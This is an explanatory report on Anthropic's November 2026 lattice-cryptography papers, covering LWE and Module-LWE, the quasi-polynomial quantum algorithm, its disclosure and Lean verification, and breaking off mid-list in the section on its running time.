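# The quantum algorithm for module lattices in Anthropic's November 2026 papers

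## What are lattice problems, and why does encryption rest on them?

Lattice-based cryptography provides encryption and digital signatures whose security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about regular grids of points, called lattices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies mainly on it to defend against future quantum computers. Two of NIST's lattice-based standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that its unreleased Claude models had found. The best known of them gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind both standards. A panel of 21 cryptographers assessed it the same day. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of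 Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks at the sizes in use, but is important because the computation it needs grows slowly as the problems get bigger.

### Grids of points

A lattice is the set of all points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a fixed set of vectors, called a basis of the lattice. A vector is an arrow, or the list of numbers that gives the position of its tip. For example, suppose two arrows on graph paper run from the origin to (12, 11) and (7, 7). The points you can reach by combining whole copies of these arrows, forwards or backwards, form a slanted grid that extends forever in all directions. The definition is the same in three dimensions or five hundred, though the grid becomes impossible to draw.

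One lattice has many bases, and some are far more useful than others. The arrows (12, 11) and (7, 7) are long and point in nearly the same direction, so it is hard to tell from them how tightly the grid is packed. We can find shorter arrows by subtraction. Taking (7, 7) from (12, 11) leaves (5, 4), taking (5, 4) from (7, 7) leaves (2, 3), and taking (2, 3) twice from (5, 4) leaves (1, −2). This arrow is about 2.2 units long, and no nonzero point of the lattice is closer to the origin. Finding a shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given any basis for it, is called the shortest vector problem.

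In two dimensions, repeated subtraction of this kind always succeeds. *An LLL Algorithm for Module Lattices*, by Lee, Pellet-Mary and colleagues, notes that the method goes back essentially to Gauss. The 1982 LLL algorithm, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, extends the idea to any number of dimensions and runs fast, but the vectors that it and its fast successors return can be too long by a factor that grows almost exponentially with the dimension.

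Cryptographers rely on an easier version of the problem, called the approximate shortest vector problem. Its solution can be any nonzero lattice vector at most γ times as long as the shortest one, where γ is a modest power of the dimension. Even this version seemed intractable for a long time. Peikert (2016) surveyed the known algorithms for such values of γ in *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography* and found that all of them took exponential time or worse, with quantum computers reducing the exponent only slightly.

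A hard problem can be used for encryption if the recipient has secret information that makes it easy to solve. In the 1990s, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed a direct way to do this with lattices. The recipient publishes a basis of long, skewed vectors and keeps private a basis of short, nearly perpendicular vectors for the same lattice. The sender chooses a lattice point that encodes the message and adds a small error to it. The recipient can recover the original point by rounding with the private basis, while rounding with the public basis usually gives the wrong point. Attackers broke this encryption scheme at practical sizes and the matching signature scheme completely, so no current standard works quite like this. But the schemes described in the rest of this report still use its central idea of hiding a lattice point with a small error.

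### What Shor's algorithm does to the older systems

The public-key systems that lattice-based systems are replacing rely on the difficulty of two other problems. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In an elliptic-curve system, the public information includes a starting point on a curve and the point reached by adding the starting point to itself a secret number of times. Finding that secret number is a case of the discrete logarithm problem.

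In the 1990s Peter Shor found quantum algorithms that solve both problems in polynomial time, which is fast enough to break the encryption that relies on them. The algorithms work because both problems contain a hidden repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half the cycle length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4, which are 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.) For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern takes astronomically many steps to repeat, and ordinary computers have no fast way to find the length of the cycle. A quantum computer can put a huge range of exponents into superposition and then apply a quantum Fourier transform, which turns the hidden repetition into something measurable. The same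 method solves discrete logarithms in essentially any group, including elliptic curves.

No quantum computer yet built can do this to a key of real size. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, which is why ML-KEM has spread faster than the new signature standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Keegan Ryan (2026) reports that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and that the designs of Signal and iMessage include it. The switch to post-quantum standards became more urgent on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They say that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses, and that the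 discovery is unrelated to the lattice papers.

Lattices appealed to cryptographers for several reasons besides their resistance to quantum attack. In *Lattice-based Cryptography*, Micciancio and Regev (2008) put the security proofs first, then efficiency and simplicity. Lattice schemes mostly add and multiply fairly small whole numbers, which any processor does well. Lattices also made possible what no other mathematics had, notably fully homomorphic encryption, which lets an untrusted machine compute on data it cannot read. By Lee and colleagues' count, 11 of the 26 candidates remaining in the second round of NIST's competition for post-quantum standards relied on lattices with extra algebraic structure.

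### Equations with small errors

Descriptions of the modern schemes rarely mention grids. The schemes are based on learning with errors (LWE), which looks like school algebra: the problem is to recover a secret from linear equations whose answers carry small random errors. Regev introduces it in *The Learning with Errors Problem* with a system of four unknowns modulo 17, but two unknowns are enough to show how the errors interfere with solving the equations.

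Working modulo 17 means that the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then wrap round, as hours do on a clock, so that 22 becomes 5. Let the secret be x = 3 and y = 5. Two exact equations about it are:

- 4x + 2y = 5 (since 12 + 10 = 22, which wraps to 5)
- 7x + y = 9 (since 21 + 5 = 26, which wraps to 9)

These equations are easy to solve. Subtracting twice the lower equation from the upper one removes y and leaves −10x = −13, which modulo 17 is the same as 7x = 4, so x = 3. Then y = 9 − 21 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Computers do this kind of elimination with thousands of unknowns.

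Now add an error of +1 to the upper answer and −1 to the lower one:

- 4x + 2y = 6
- 7x + y = 8

The same elimination gives −10x = −10, hence x = 1 and y = 1. This result is wrong, but nothing in the calculation shows it. Subtracting the lower equation twice also doubled its error, so two errors of size 1 combined into an error of 3, and dividing to isolate x distorted it further. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination has to combine hundreds of equations, and the accumulated error obscures almost all the information about the secret.

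A third noisy equation exposes the mistake. Suppose it is 2x + 9y = 1, where the exact answer would have been 0. The pair (1, 1) gives 11, which is seven steps from 1 even by the shorter way round the clock, too far for an error of one step to explain. The true secret, (3, 5), gives 0, which is one step off. Still, exposing a wrong answer is much easier than finding the right one. Two other pairs, (8, 4) and (13, 3), also fit all three equations to within one step. A fourth equation, such as 5x + 3y = 12, rules them out and leaves only (3, 5).

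Enough equations determine the secret, but finding it is hard. With two unknowns modulo 17, there are 289 pairs to try. With 256 unknowns, there are about $10^{315}$ candidates. One cleverer method, from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, looks for small groups of equations whose sum isolates a single unknown, which keeps the error somewhat under control. But the number of equations it needs grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

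Treating the answers to the four equations as the coordinates of a single point turns the equations into a lattice problem. The exact answers are the point (5, 9, 0, 13) in four-dimensional space. If x and y range over all whole numbers, and any multiple of 17 can be added to each coordinate, the possible exact answers form a lattice. The noisy answers, (6, 8, 1, 12), lie off that lattice, at a distance of exactly 2 from the right point. Recovering the secret amounts to finding the lattice point to which the errors were added.

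*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev 2024, a revised version of a paper first published in 2005) turned this problem into a public-key cryptosystem simple enough to run by hand. The four noisy equations are the public key and (3, 5) is the private key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. Adding the ones with answers 6 and 1, for example, gives 6x + 11y = 7. The sender transmits this equation unchanged to send a 0, or adds 8, roughly half of 17, to the answer to send a 1, which gives 6x + 11y = 15. If the recipient gets the second equation, they substitute the private key, find that 6x + 11y should be 73, which wraps to 5, and subtract 5 from 15. The result is 10, which is much nearer to 8 than to 0, so the bit was a 1. An eavesdropper who used the false solution (1, 1) would get 15, which is only 2 away from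 wrapping back to 0, and would wrongly read the bit as a 0.

### Regev's reduction

The same 2005 paper gave a stronger reason to trust LWE than its resistance to a few clever attacks. Regev proved that any efficient algorithm for LWE, with suitable choices of modulus and error, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate short-vector problems on every lattice of the same dimension, including the hardest ones. The proof uses the hypothetical LWE solver repeatedly to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors, and one step in each round needs a quantum computer.

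The phrase "including the hardest ones" matters most because a problem can have some very hard instances and still be easy on average. Such a problem would be useless for cryptography, since a computer that makes a key picks an instance at random. Ajtai showed in 1996 that random instances of certain lattice problems are as hard as the worst instances of related problems, and Regev's theorem extends that guarantee to a problem well suited to encryption. Peikert later partly removed the quantum step, but his result requires either a much larger modulus or a less standard lattice problem.

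However, the theorem's guarantee that LWE is hard depends on the assumption that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Regev acknowledged that the only evidence for this was that nobody had found a quantum algorithm that did better than the classical ones, but guessed in a footnote that the assumption was true. The theorem also implies that an efficient solution to LWE would give a quantum algorithm for these problems on general lattices. Regev has said that the possibility of finding new quantum algorithms this way was the original motivation for the work.

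### From numbers to polynomials

Plain LWE needs large public keys. A scheme with n unknowns needs at least about n equations with n coefficients each, so its public key holds on the order of n² numbers. This was already a big improvement on Ajtai and Dwork's 1997 lattice cryptosystem, the first with a worst-case security proof, which would have needed public keys of several gigabits for real security. But keys that grow as n² are still awkward for a web browser that opens a new connection every few seconds.

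The remedy is to let one row of coefficients generate the others. Take n = 4 and read the list (2, 7, 1, 5) as the polynomial 2 + 7x + x² + 5x³. Here x is no longer an unknown to solve for. It only marks the positions in the list. Add one rule: x⁴ equals −1. Multiplying the polynomial by x moves every coefficient one place to the right, and the 5, which would have become 5x⁴, drops off the end and comes back at the front as −5. Repeating the step gives the whole table:

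| Multiply by | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7, 1, 5 |
| x | −5, 2, 7, 1 |
| x² | −1, −5, 2, 7 |
| x³ | −7, −1, −5, 2 |

The four coefficients of this polynomial determine all sixteen numbers in the table. Multiplying it by a secret polynomial adds up the four rows, each multiplied by one of the secret's coefficients, so a single polynomial multiplication gives four linear equations. At n = 256, a polynomial's 256 coefficients determine a table of 65,536 numbers. The arithmetic is also faster, because fast Fourier methods multiply two such polynomials in little more than n steps, while using the full table would take n².

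A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply. A power-of-two cyclotomic ring consists of polynomials with n coefficients, where n is a power of two and $x^n = -1$. It is called "cyclotomic", meaning circle-dividing, because the complex numbers that satisfy $x^n = -1$ are evenly spaced around a circle.

Without the minus sign in the rule $x^n = -1$, the scheme would be insecure. Under the rule $x^n = 1$, an attacker could set x to 1, which replaces each polynomial with the sum of its coefficients. The n equations would reduce to one equation with one unknown, and since the sum of many small errors is still fairly small, the attacker could easily tell noisy answers from random numbers. Regev traces this weakness to x − 1 being a factor of $x^n - 1$. The polynomial $x^n + 1$, with n a power of two, has no factors of lower degree over the rational numbers. Algebraic structure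 can therefore weaken a scheme, and designers chose a ring without this known weakness.

Ring-LWE is LWE with single polynomials in place of rows of numbers. The secret is a polynomial s. The attacker sees pairs of polynomials (a, b) and has to find s. In each pair, a is random and b = a·s + e, where e is a fresh polynomial with small coefficients. Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev introduced the problem in 2010.

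In Module-LWE, the secret is a list of k polynomials, $s_1$ to $s_k$, and each noisy equation has the form $b = a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_k s_k + e$. With k = 1 this is Ring-LWE. If each polynomial is instead a single number, it is plain LWE with k unknowns. Langlois and Stehlé (2015), in *Worst-case to average-case reductions for module lattices*, present it as a bridge between the two. Module-LWE appeals to engineers because it offers more choice of size. Power-of-two rings come only in sizes that double (256, 512, 1,024 and so on), while a module scheme can keep one ring and add polynomials as needed. At n = 256 and k = 3, the secret has 768 coefficients, and a square array of nine random polynomials, 2,304 numbers in all, replaces a table of 589,824 numbers.

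Such a system has a degree, n, which is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and a rank, k, which is the number of polynomial components. The Anthropic result treats the two very differently. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both fix the degree at 256 and gain security by raising the rank.

Module-LWE uses module lattices, also called structured lattices, and those of rank one are called ideal lattices. A lattice without any such pattern is unstructured. The compact keys come with a narrower guarantee, because Regev's theorem connects plain LWE to all lattices, while the corresponding theorems connect Ring-LWE only to ideal lattices and Module-LWE only to module lattices. If the algebraic pattern made problems on those lattices easier, the proofs would still be correct but would no longer show that the encryption is secure. In the LWE survey, Regev knew of no way to exploit the pattern and thought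 it reasonable to conjecture that problems on ideal lattices were still hard, but he also raised the possibility that they were easier than problems on general lattices. Doubts have grown since then, and the cr.yp.to blog (2026) claims that no expert would now rest security on ideal lattices. For years, the best practical attacks treated module lattices like unstructured ones.

### How fast costs grow

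Most claims about lattice algorithms describe how the running time grows as n increases. Four classes of growth come up repeatedly. The last two columns of the table give values for one example from each class, with logarithms to base 2. These values illustrate the functions and are not estimates of any attack.

| Class | Running time grows like | Example | At n = 256 | At n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
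| Polynomial | a fixed power of n | $n^2$ | $2^{16}$ | $2^{40}$ |
| Quasi-polynomial | n raised to a power of log n | $n^{\log n}$ | $2^{64}$ | $2^{400}$ |
| Subexponential | 2 raised to something that grows more slowly than n | $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ | $2^{16}$ | $2^{1{,}024}$ |
| Exponential | 2 raised to a multiple of n | $2^n$ | $2^{256}$ | $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ |

(Strictly speaking, polynomial and quasi-polynomial times are subexponential too, but people usually keep the word for the territory between quasi-polynomial and exponential.)

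The column for n = 256 correctly shows the quasi-polynomial example as far larger than the subexponential one. The two do not become equal until n = 65,536, and the quasi-polynomial function is smaller for every larger n. Statements about growth are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the amount of computation changes as the input becomes very large. They don't by themselves determine the amount needed at a given size. The classification also leaves out constants, which can make the functions cross at a much larger n.

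An algorithm with a better asymptotic running time may only help on inputs too large to exist in practice. On 26 October 2026, the month before Anthropic's papers, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas has no subexponential algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to work out when the new algorithm does more than try every possibility. For the version that attains the main theorem's bound, the formula must have at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation. These attacks run in slightly subexponential time and don't need a quantum computer.

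## What did Anthropic publish, and how was it found and checked?

Anthropic's lattice results are separate from the attacks that build on OpenAI's refutation. Anthropic published them as four papers in formal-math, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with formal proofs that a computer can check. In *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026) lists 541 pages and 132 main theorems, based on the repository itself.

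Only one of the papers describes an attack. The other three are mostly about reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another. (Regev's theorem about LWE is a reduction.) Besides LWE and the shortest vector problem, or SVP, their titles name three related problems:

- GapSVP: decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is at most some given length or more than γ times that length, without having to find it.
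- SIVP, the shortest independent vectors problem: find a full set of short lattice vectors in independent directions, so two of them in the plane and 500 in 500 dimensions.
- SIS, the short integer solution problem: given random vectors modulo some number, find small whole-number multiples of them, not all zero, that add up to zero.

| Paper | Pages | Main theorems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Galactic quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral and module lattices* | 283 | 81 | A quantum computer can solve several lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. |
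| *Approximate search SVP reduces to SIS and SIVP and, quantumly, to LWE and GapSVP* | 114 | 24 | An efficient method for SIS or SIVP would also find approximately shortest vectors. So would one for LWE or GapSVP, with the help of a quantum computer. |
| *A converse of the dual attack, and a quantum equivalence…* | 95 | 19 | When the errors are small enough, an efficient quantum algorithm for either SIVP or LWE would give one for the other. |
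| *Public-key encryption from GapSVP within Õ(n), classically* | 49 | 8 | There is a public-key encryption scheme that is secure as long as GapSVP is hard for γ of about n, the dimension. The proof needs no quantum computer. |

Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it helps only on inputs too large to occur in practice. The word was added late to the title of the attack paper.

### From the drafts to publication

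Anthropic sent out drafts on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that they went to independent cryptographers and the US government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the panel that later assessed the papers, writes that Anthropic shared the drafts with "several of us", so some of its 21 members may have had much less than two weeks with them. Many accounts say only that Anthropic gave the drafts to the group.

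The result did not stay secret. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist with a widely read blog, wrote that AI labs almost certainly had at least one major cryptographic result, though he was much less sure what it was. According to 每日天使, the rumours included a break of LWE, a fast way to factor RSA keys and a proof that P equals NP. *The Guardian* reported on the rumours on Saturday 28 November. The same day the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

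CIRG became publicly known that weekend, and the news did not calm people down. Its website listed 21 cryptographers, including Dan Boneh, Matthew Green and Chris Peikert. They came from industry and from universities and research institutions in the United States, Europe and Asia, and all served in a personal capacity. The site also listed a statement as "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on X, according to Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Weis then posted that CIRG was "not an Anthropic group" and that his earlier post had not hinted at anything. Anthropic published the papers the next day.

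CIRG's independence is unclear. Anthropic decided who saw the drafts and when, and as of 29 November the website did not explain how CIRG chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority. But its members have little obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Peikert, for example, helped to introduce Ring-LWE, one of the problems the new algorithm attacks.

The title of the attack paper leaked before the paper was published. Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, posted a cryptographic hash of the title on X. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. There is no known practical way to recover the text from a good hash function's output, but anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and see whether the two strings match. Cryptographers therefore use hashes to prove later that they already knew something, as Hoskinson could do by revealing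 the title after publication.

This works only if the text is hard to guess, and the titles of cryptography papers consist largely of standard phrases. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Anthropic's own Fable, to help guess titles until one produced the right hash. According to the time stamps in X's post numbers, Hoskinson posted the hash at about 01:45 UTC on 30 November, and DeBono posted his answer a little over ten hours later. Adding a few random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented the title from being guessed this way.

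The title that DeBono recovered began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices" and went on to specify small rank and power-of-two cyclotomic rings. A specialist could recognize the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But the title didn't indicate how much computation the algorithms would need, and it lacked the word "galactic". A few hours before the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", but that the attack was apparently impractical even with a large quantum computer.

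After the papers came out, Aaronson updated the post. Tsai (2026) quotes the new version in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. In it, Aaronson says the most important new information is that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The effect on encryption might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. Aaronson also changed the description of Hoskinson from one of the cryptographers briefed on the result to "a cryptocurrency executive", which leaves it unclear whether Hoskinson got the title from Anthropic or second-hand.

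Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. His objection has some merit, because for most of a day the public had an alarming title and no way to judge it. But the two weeks also gave reviewers time to work on how much computation the attack would need, and allowed CIRG to publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Anthropic had followed a similar procedure when its researchers found an attack on the signature scheme HAWK, telling the scheme's designers in June 2026 and the public in July.

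About an hour before the release, Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reported that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT did not expect the work to threaten today's encryption, and that a US government source had described it as theoretical. The papers entered the repository at 22:47 UTC on 30 November. They contain no attack on RSA, so they cannot account for the rumours about factoring. The rumours may have been baseless, or garbled accounts of the separate weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December.

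### Claude's part

Anthropic credits the results to "an internal research Claude model", according to the repository's introductory file as quoted by 每日天使. It also says that AI models wrote the formal proofs. Otto says unreleased Claude models produced the research as part of Anthropic's effort to test what its systems can do. Published accounts do not name the model.

They are also vague about how much people contributed. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who obtained a copy of the results, thought the results seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. 每日天使 thinks people's part was to pose the problem, organise the checking and handle the disclosure. Both are outsiders' interpretations, and "prompting" could cover anything from a single request to months of expert steering. Someone who tells a model to look for a quantum algorithm for module lattices of small rank has already made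 a valuable choice, and a much bigger one than someone who tells it to look for weaknesses in cryptography.

Anthropic gave more detail about its attack on HAWK, which it described as the work of one of its researchers together with a named model, Mythos Preview. It reported that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Published accounts of the lattice papers do not include the time or cost, the number of people involved, the instructions given to the model or the number of failed attempts.

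The missing information affects how to judge Anthropic's failed searches as well as who deserves credit. Anthropic told the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) that it had found no better attack of any kind on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on those that use structured ones. A failed search is much better evidence that a system is strong if the model spent months on it rather than an afternoon. CIRG members seem to have had this in mind when they urged AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

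### What Lean checked

Nobody can properly referee 541 pages of new mathematics in two weeks. Researchers would normally spend the first months after such a claim looking for a mistake, and Aaronson, who had not yet seen the paper, wrote on the explicit assumption that the result was correct. Anthropic dealt with most of this problem by publishing formal proofs in Lean 4, the current version of the Lean proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which users can define mathematical objects and state and prove things about them. The software then checks the proofs "down to their logical foundation", in the words of the Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library*.

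The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how this differs from a proof on paper. A number is defined as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The sum of two even numbers, a + a and b + b, is (a + b) + (a + b), which has the required form, and on paper the proof is finished. In Lean, a person or an automated routine must also justify swapping the middle two terms of a + a + b + b, using the rules that numbers in a sum can be reordered and regrouped. Those rules need proofs too, which Lean's library derives from the definition of addition.

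Research papers skip thousands of steps like this one and rely on older papers that skip thousands more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that a formal proof has to start from the tiny fraction of mathematics that people have already formalized, and that mathematicians expected formalizing the theorem to take years. AI models wrote all of the formal proof for the lattice papers.

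AI models found the results and then wrote the proofs that confirm them. This doesn't make the reasoning itself less reliable, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. Anyone can repeat the check. 每日天使 reports that it takes a little over an hour on a machine with 12 processor cores and 12 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has.

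The formal proofs cover all 132 main theorems and 190 intermediate statements. The attack paper accounts for 81 of the main theorems and 104 of the intermediate statements. Most mathematicians would call only a handful of results in a paper its main theorems, so the 81 presumably include many that an ordinary summary would leave out. The quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE is proved, but CIRG's figure for the resources the attack would need against the actual standards is an estimate that the group made with the help of AI models.

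However, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose someone defined the shortest vector problem in Lean and left out the word "nonzero". Every lattice contains the origin, which has length zero, so the shortest vector would always be the zero vector. A program that ignored its input and printed zeros would then solve the problem as defined, instantly and in any number of dimensions. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this, but the theorem wouldn't be about the problem that matters to cryptographers.

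A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other. If a statement began "for every modulus that is both even and odd", anything at all could follow, including a fast attack on ML-KEM, because no such modulus exists. For theorems about running time, the definition of a computational step needs the same scrutiny. If a single step could do an unlimited amount of work, every problem would have a fast algorithm. (These are invented examples of what a reader should look for. Nobody has reported such errors in Anthropic's statements.)

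Writing correct formal statements is known to be hard. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, warns in a note on accuracy that it is especially hard when the statements have no proofs. One reason is that trying to prove a statement tends to expose mistakes in it, because the proof will get stuck if a slip has made the statement false. Anthropic's statements all have proofs, so they have passed this test. But the test doesn't catch slips that make a theorem easier to prove, such as the missing "nonzero".

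Anthropic acknowledges this limit. According to 每日天使's account of the repository's introductory file, readers have to trust the formal statements and definitions, the checking program and its settings. The settings matter because Lean lets a writer declare something true without proof, as an axiom, and the check has to reject any axioms beyond the standard ones. Readers also have to judge whether the formal statements mean the same as the text of the papers.

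Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist, thinks people too easily forget that formal correctness does not show that the formal theorems match every published claim. *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a short post on his blog, explains this and links to a file named "departures" in Anthropic's own repository. DeMillo also argues more broadly that mathematics becomes reliable because people read proofs, argue about them and use them, and that a successful machine check can tempt people to skip that work. This argument goes back to a 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. His cautionary example is SIFT, a NASA project of the 1980s whose backers claimed more for formal verification than they had achieved. Only an independent review exposed the gaps.

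People still have to read the papers, as DeMillo says, but the Lean proofs leave them far less to check. A referee can compare 132 formal statements, and the definitions they use, with the corresponding passages in the papers, rather than follow every argument in 541 pages, where one wrong step could invalidate the result. The comparison would still take several days for someone who knows both lattices and Lean, and few people know both well. CIRG did not say in its statement whether any of its members have done it.

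## Which problem does the quantum algorithm solve, and how fast?

The attack paper's most prominent result, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) summarizes in a footnote, concerns module lattices of rank k over power-of-two cyclotomic rings of degree n. A quantum computer can solve certain problems about these lattices in time

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\cdot\log n}$$

where poly(k) stands for some fixed polynomial in k. If the rank stays the same while the degree grows, the formula simplifies to $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is quasi-polynomial.

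### Which versions of the problems

The problems include "some versions" of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, each of which is a family of problems. Setting up a Module-LWE problem means choosing the degree, the rank, the modulus (17 in the small example earlier) and the size of the errors. An algorithm can be fast for some choices and useless for others. Ryan lists the modulus, the error size and the rank among the factors that strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Aaronson, writing before the paper came out, left out the qualification "some versions" and concluded that neither problem could still count as hard for quantum computers.

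The modulus and the error size matter mainly through their ratio. In the earlier example, errors of 1 modulo 17 let two wrong answers fit three equations. With the same errors and a modulus in the billions, a wrong answer would almost always miss by millions, and two or three equations would rule it out. In lattice terms, the noisy point would lie much closer to the right lattice point than to any other. When the ratio of modulus to error grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, the LLL algorithm from 1982 can find the secret in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. At the other extreme, errors that are equally likely to take any value modulo 17 destroy all information about the secret, so no algorithm can recover it. Cryptographic schemes use ratios between these extremes. ML-KEM works modulo 3,329 with errors of at most 3, and ML-DSA works modulo 8,380,417 with errors of at most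 4.

A fast algorithm for Module-LWE with enormous moduli would therefore not be new. CIRG gives no numerical limits on the modulus or the errors, but its conclusions show that the new result goes well beyond this easy case. It says that if ML-KEM and ML-DSA "were scaled up in a certain way", their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people had believed. This follows only if the algorithm works for problems that resemble the ones behind the standards but have a larger degree. Anyone checking whether the theorem applies to another scheme would still need the exact limits, since designers choose quite different moduli and errors for different purposes.

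The algorithm also applies to a second problem, Module-SIS, according to an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reported in EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026). Module-SIS is the short integer solution problem with polynomials in place of numbers. The version with numbers can be illustrated with the coefficients of the four noisy equations from the earlier example, (4, 2), (7, 1), (2, 9) and (5, 3). The task is to find small multiples of these pairs that add up to zero modulo 17. One solution is to take the first pair twice, then subtract the second three times and the third twice, which gives (−17, −17), or (0, 0) modulo 17.

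Doing the same to the noisy answers shows how SIS is related to LWE. Twice 6, minus three times 8, minus twice 1 is −14, which wraps to 3. The secret has cancelled out, leaving only a combination of the errors. If the answers had been random numbers, every result from 0 to 16 would have been equally likely. So someone who can find small enough solutions to SIS can tell LWE equations from random ones, given enough equations. ML-DSA relies on both problems being hard. Roughly speaking, the difficulty of Module-LWE protects the private key, and that of Module-SIS prevents forged signatures.

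The result is also limited to one family of rings, the power-of-two cyclotomic rings. The running time above doesn't apply to schemes that some designers have proposed with other rings, but NIST's designs all use power-of-two rings. Ryan includes FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, among those whose security analyses the new algorithm could affect. FN-DSA uses a related problem called NTRU, in which the attacker sees the quotient of two polynomials with small coefficients and has to recover the two polynomials. Its lattices have rank two. The stronger version of FN-DSA raises the degree from 512 to 1,024, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank.

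### Integral lattices

The paper's title refers to algorithms for "integral and module lattices". A lattice is integral if the dot product of any two of its vectors is a whole number. (The dot product of (12, 11) and (7, 7), for example, is 12 × 7 + 11 × 7 = 161.) Every lattice whose points have whole-number coordinates is integral, including those that come from plain LWE. Many others become integral when enlarged. In a grid of equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, two sides of a triangle, taken as vectors from their shared corner, have a dot product of ½. Making the grid √2 times larger doubles every dot product, which makes them all whole numbers.

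Scaling up a lattice doesn't make its short vectors harder to find. Restricting the result to integral lattices therefore excludes almost nothing by itself, and a quasi-polynomial algorithm that found short vectors in every integral lattice would break plain LWE. Yet Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. That statement and the result for integral lattices can both be true only if the result has a further condition that the lattices in those systems don't meet.

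A limit on volume is one example of a condition that would do this. The volume of a lattice is the area of the parallelogram between its basis vectors, or the equivalent in more dimensions, and it is the same for every basis. An integral lattice has a volume of at least 1, and the ones with a volume of exactly 1 are unusual. The lattice from the four equations modulo 17 has a volume of 17², or 289. For unstructured systems of a realistic size, the volume can have thousands of digits. An algorithm that needed a small volume could be fast on some integral lattices and still be no help against these systems. (This is an illustration. CIRG's statement does not discuss integral lattices.)

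The draft's longer title, which referred to "Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings", allows another explanation. The phrase "of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings" could describe both kinds of lattice. If it does, the integral lattices have the same algebraic structure as the module lattices, and there is no conflict. In either case, CIRG's word "mainstream" does not rule out a faster attack on some less common system that uses unstructured lattices.

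### Reading the running time

The formula $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\cdot\log n}$ is short, but it leaves several things unspecified.

- **n** is the degree, the number of coefficients in each polynomial. It appears both as the number raised to a power and inside the power.
- **log n** is the logarithm of n, here to base 2. Since 256 is $2^8$, log 256 is 8.
- **k** is the rank, the number of polynomial components.
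- **poly(k)** could be k itself, or k², or 50k⁴. CIRG does not specify the polynomial.
- **O(log n)**, in the simplified version, means at most some constant times log n once n is large enough.

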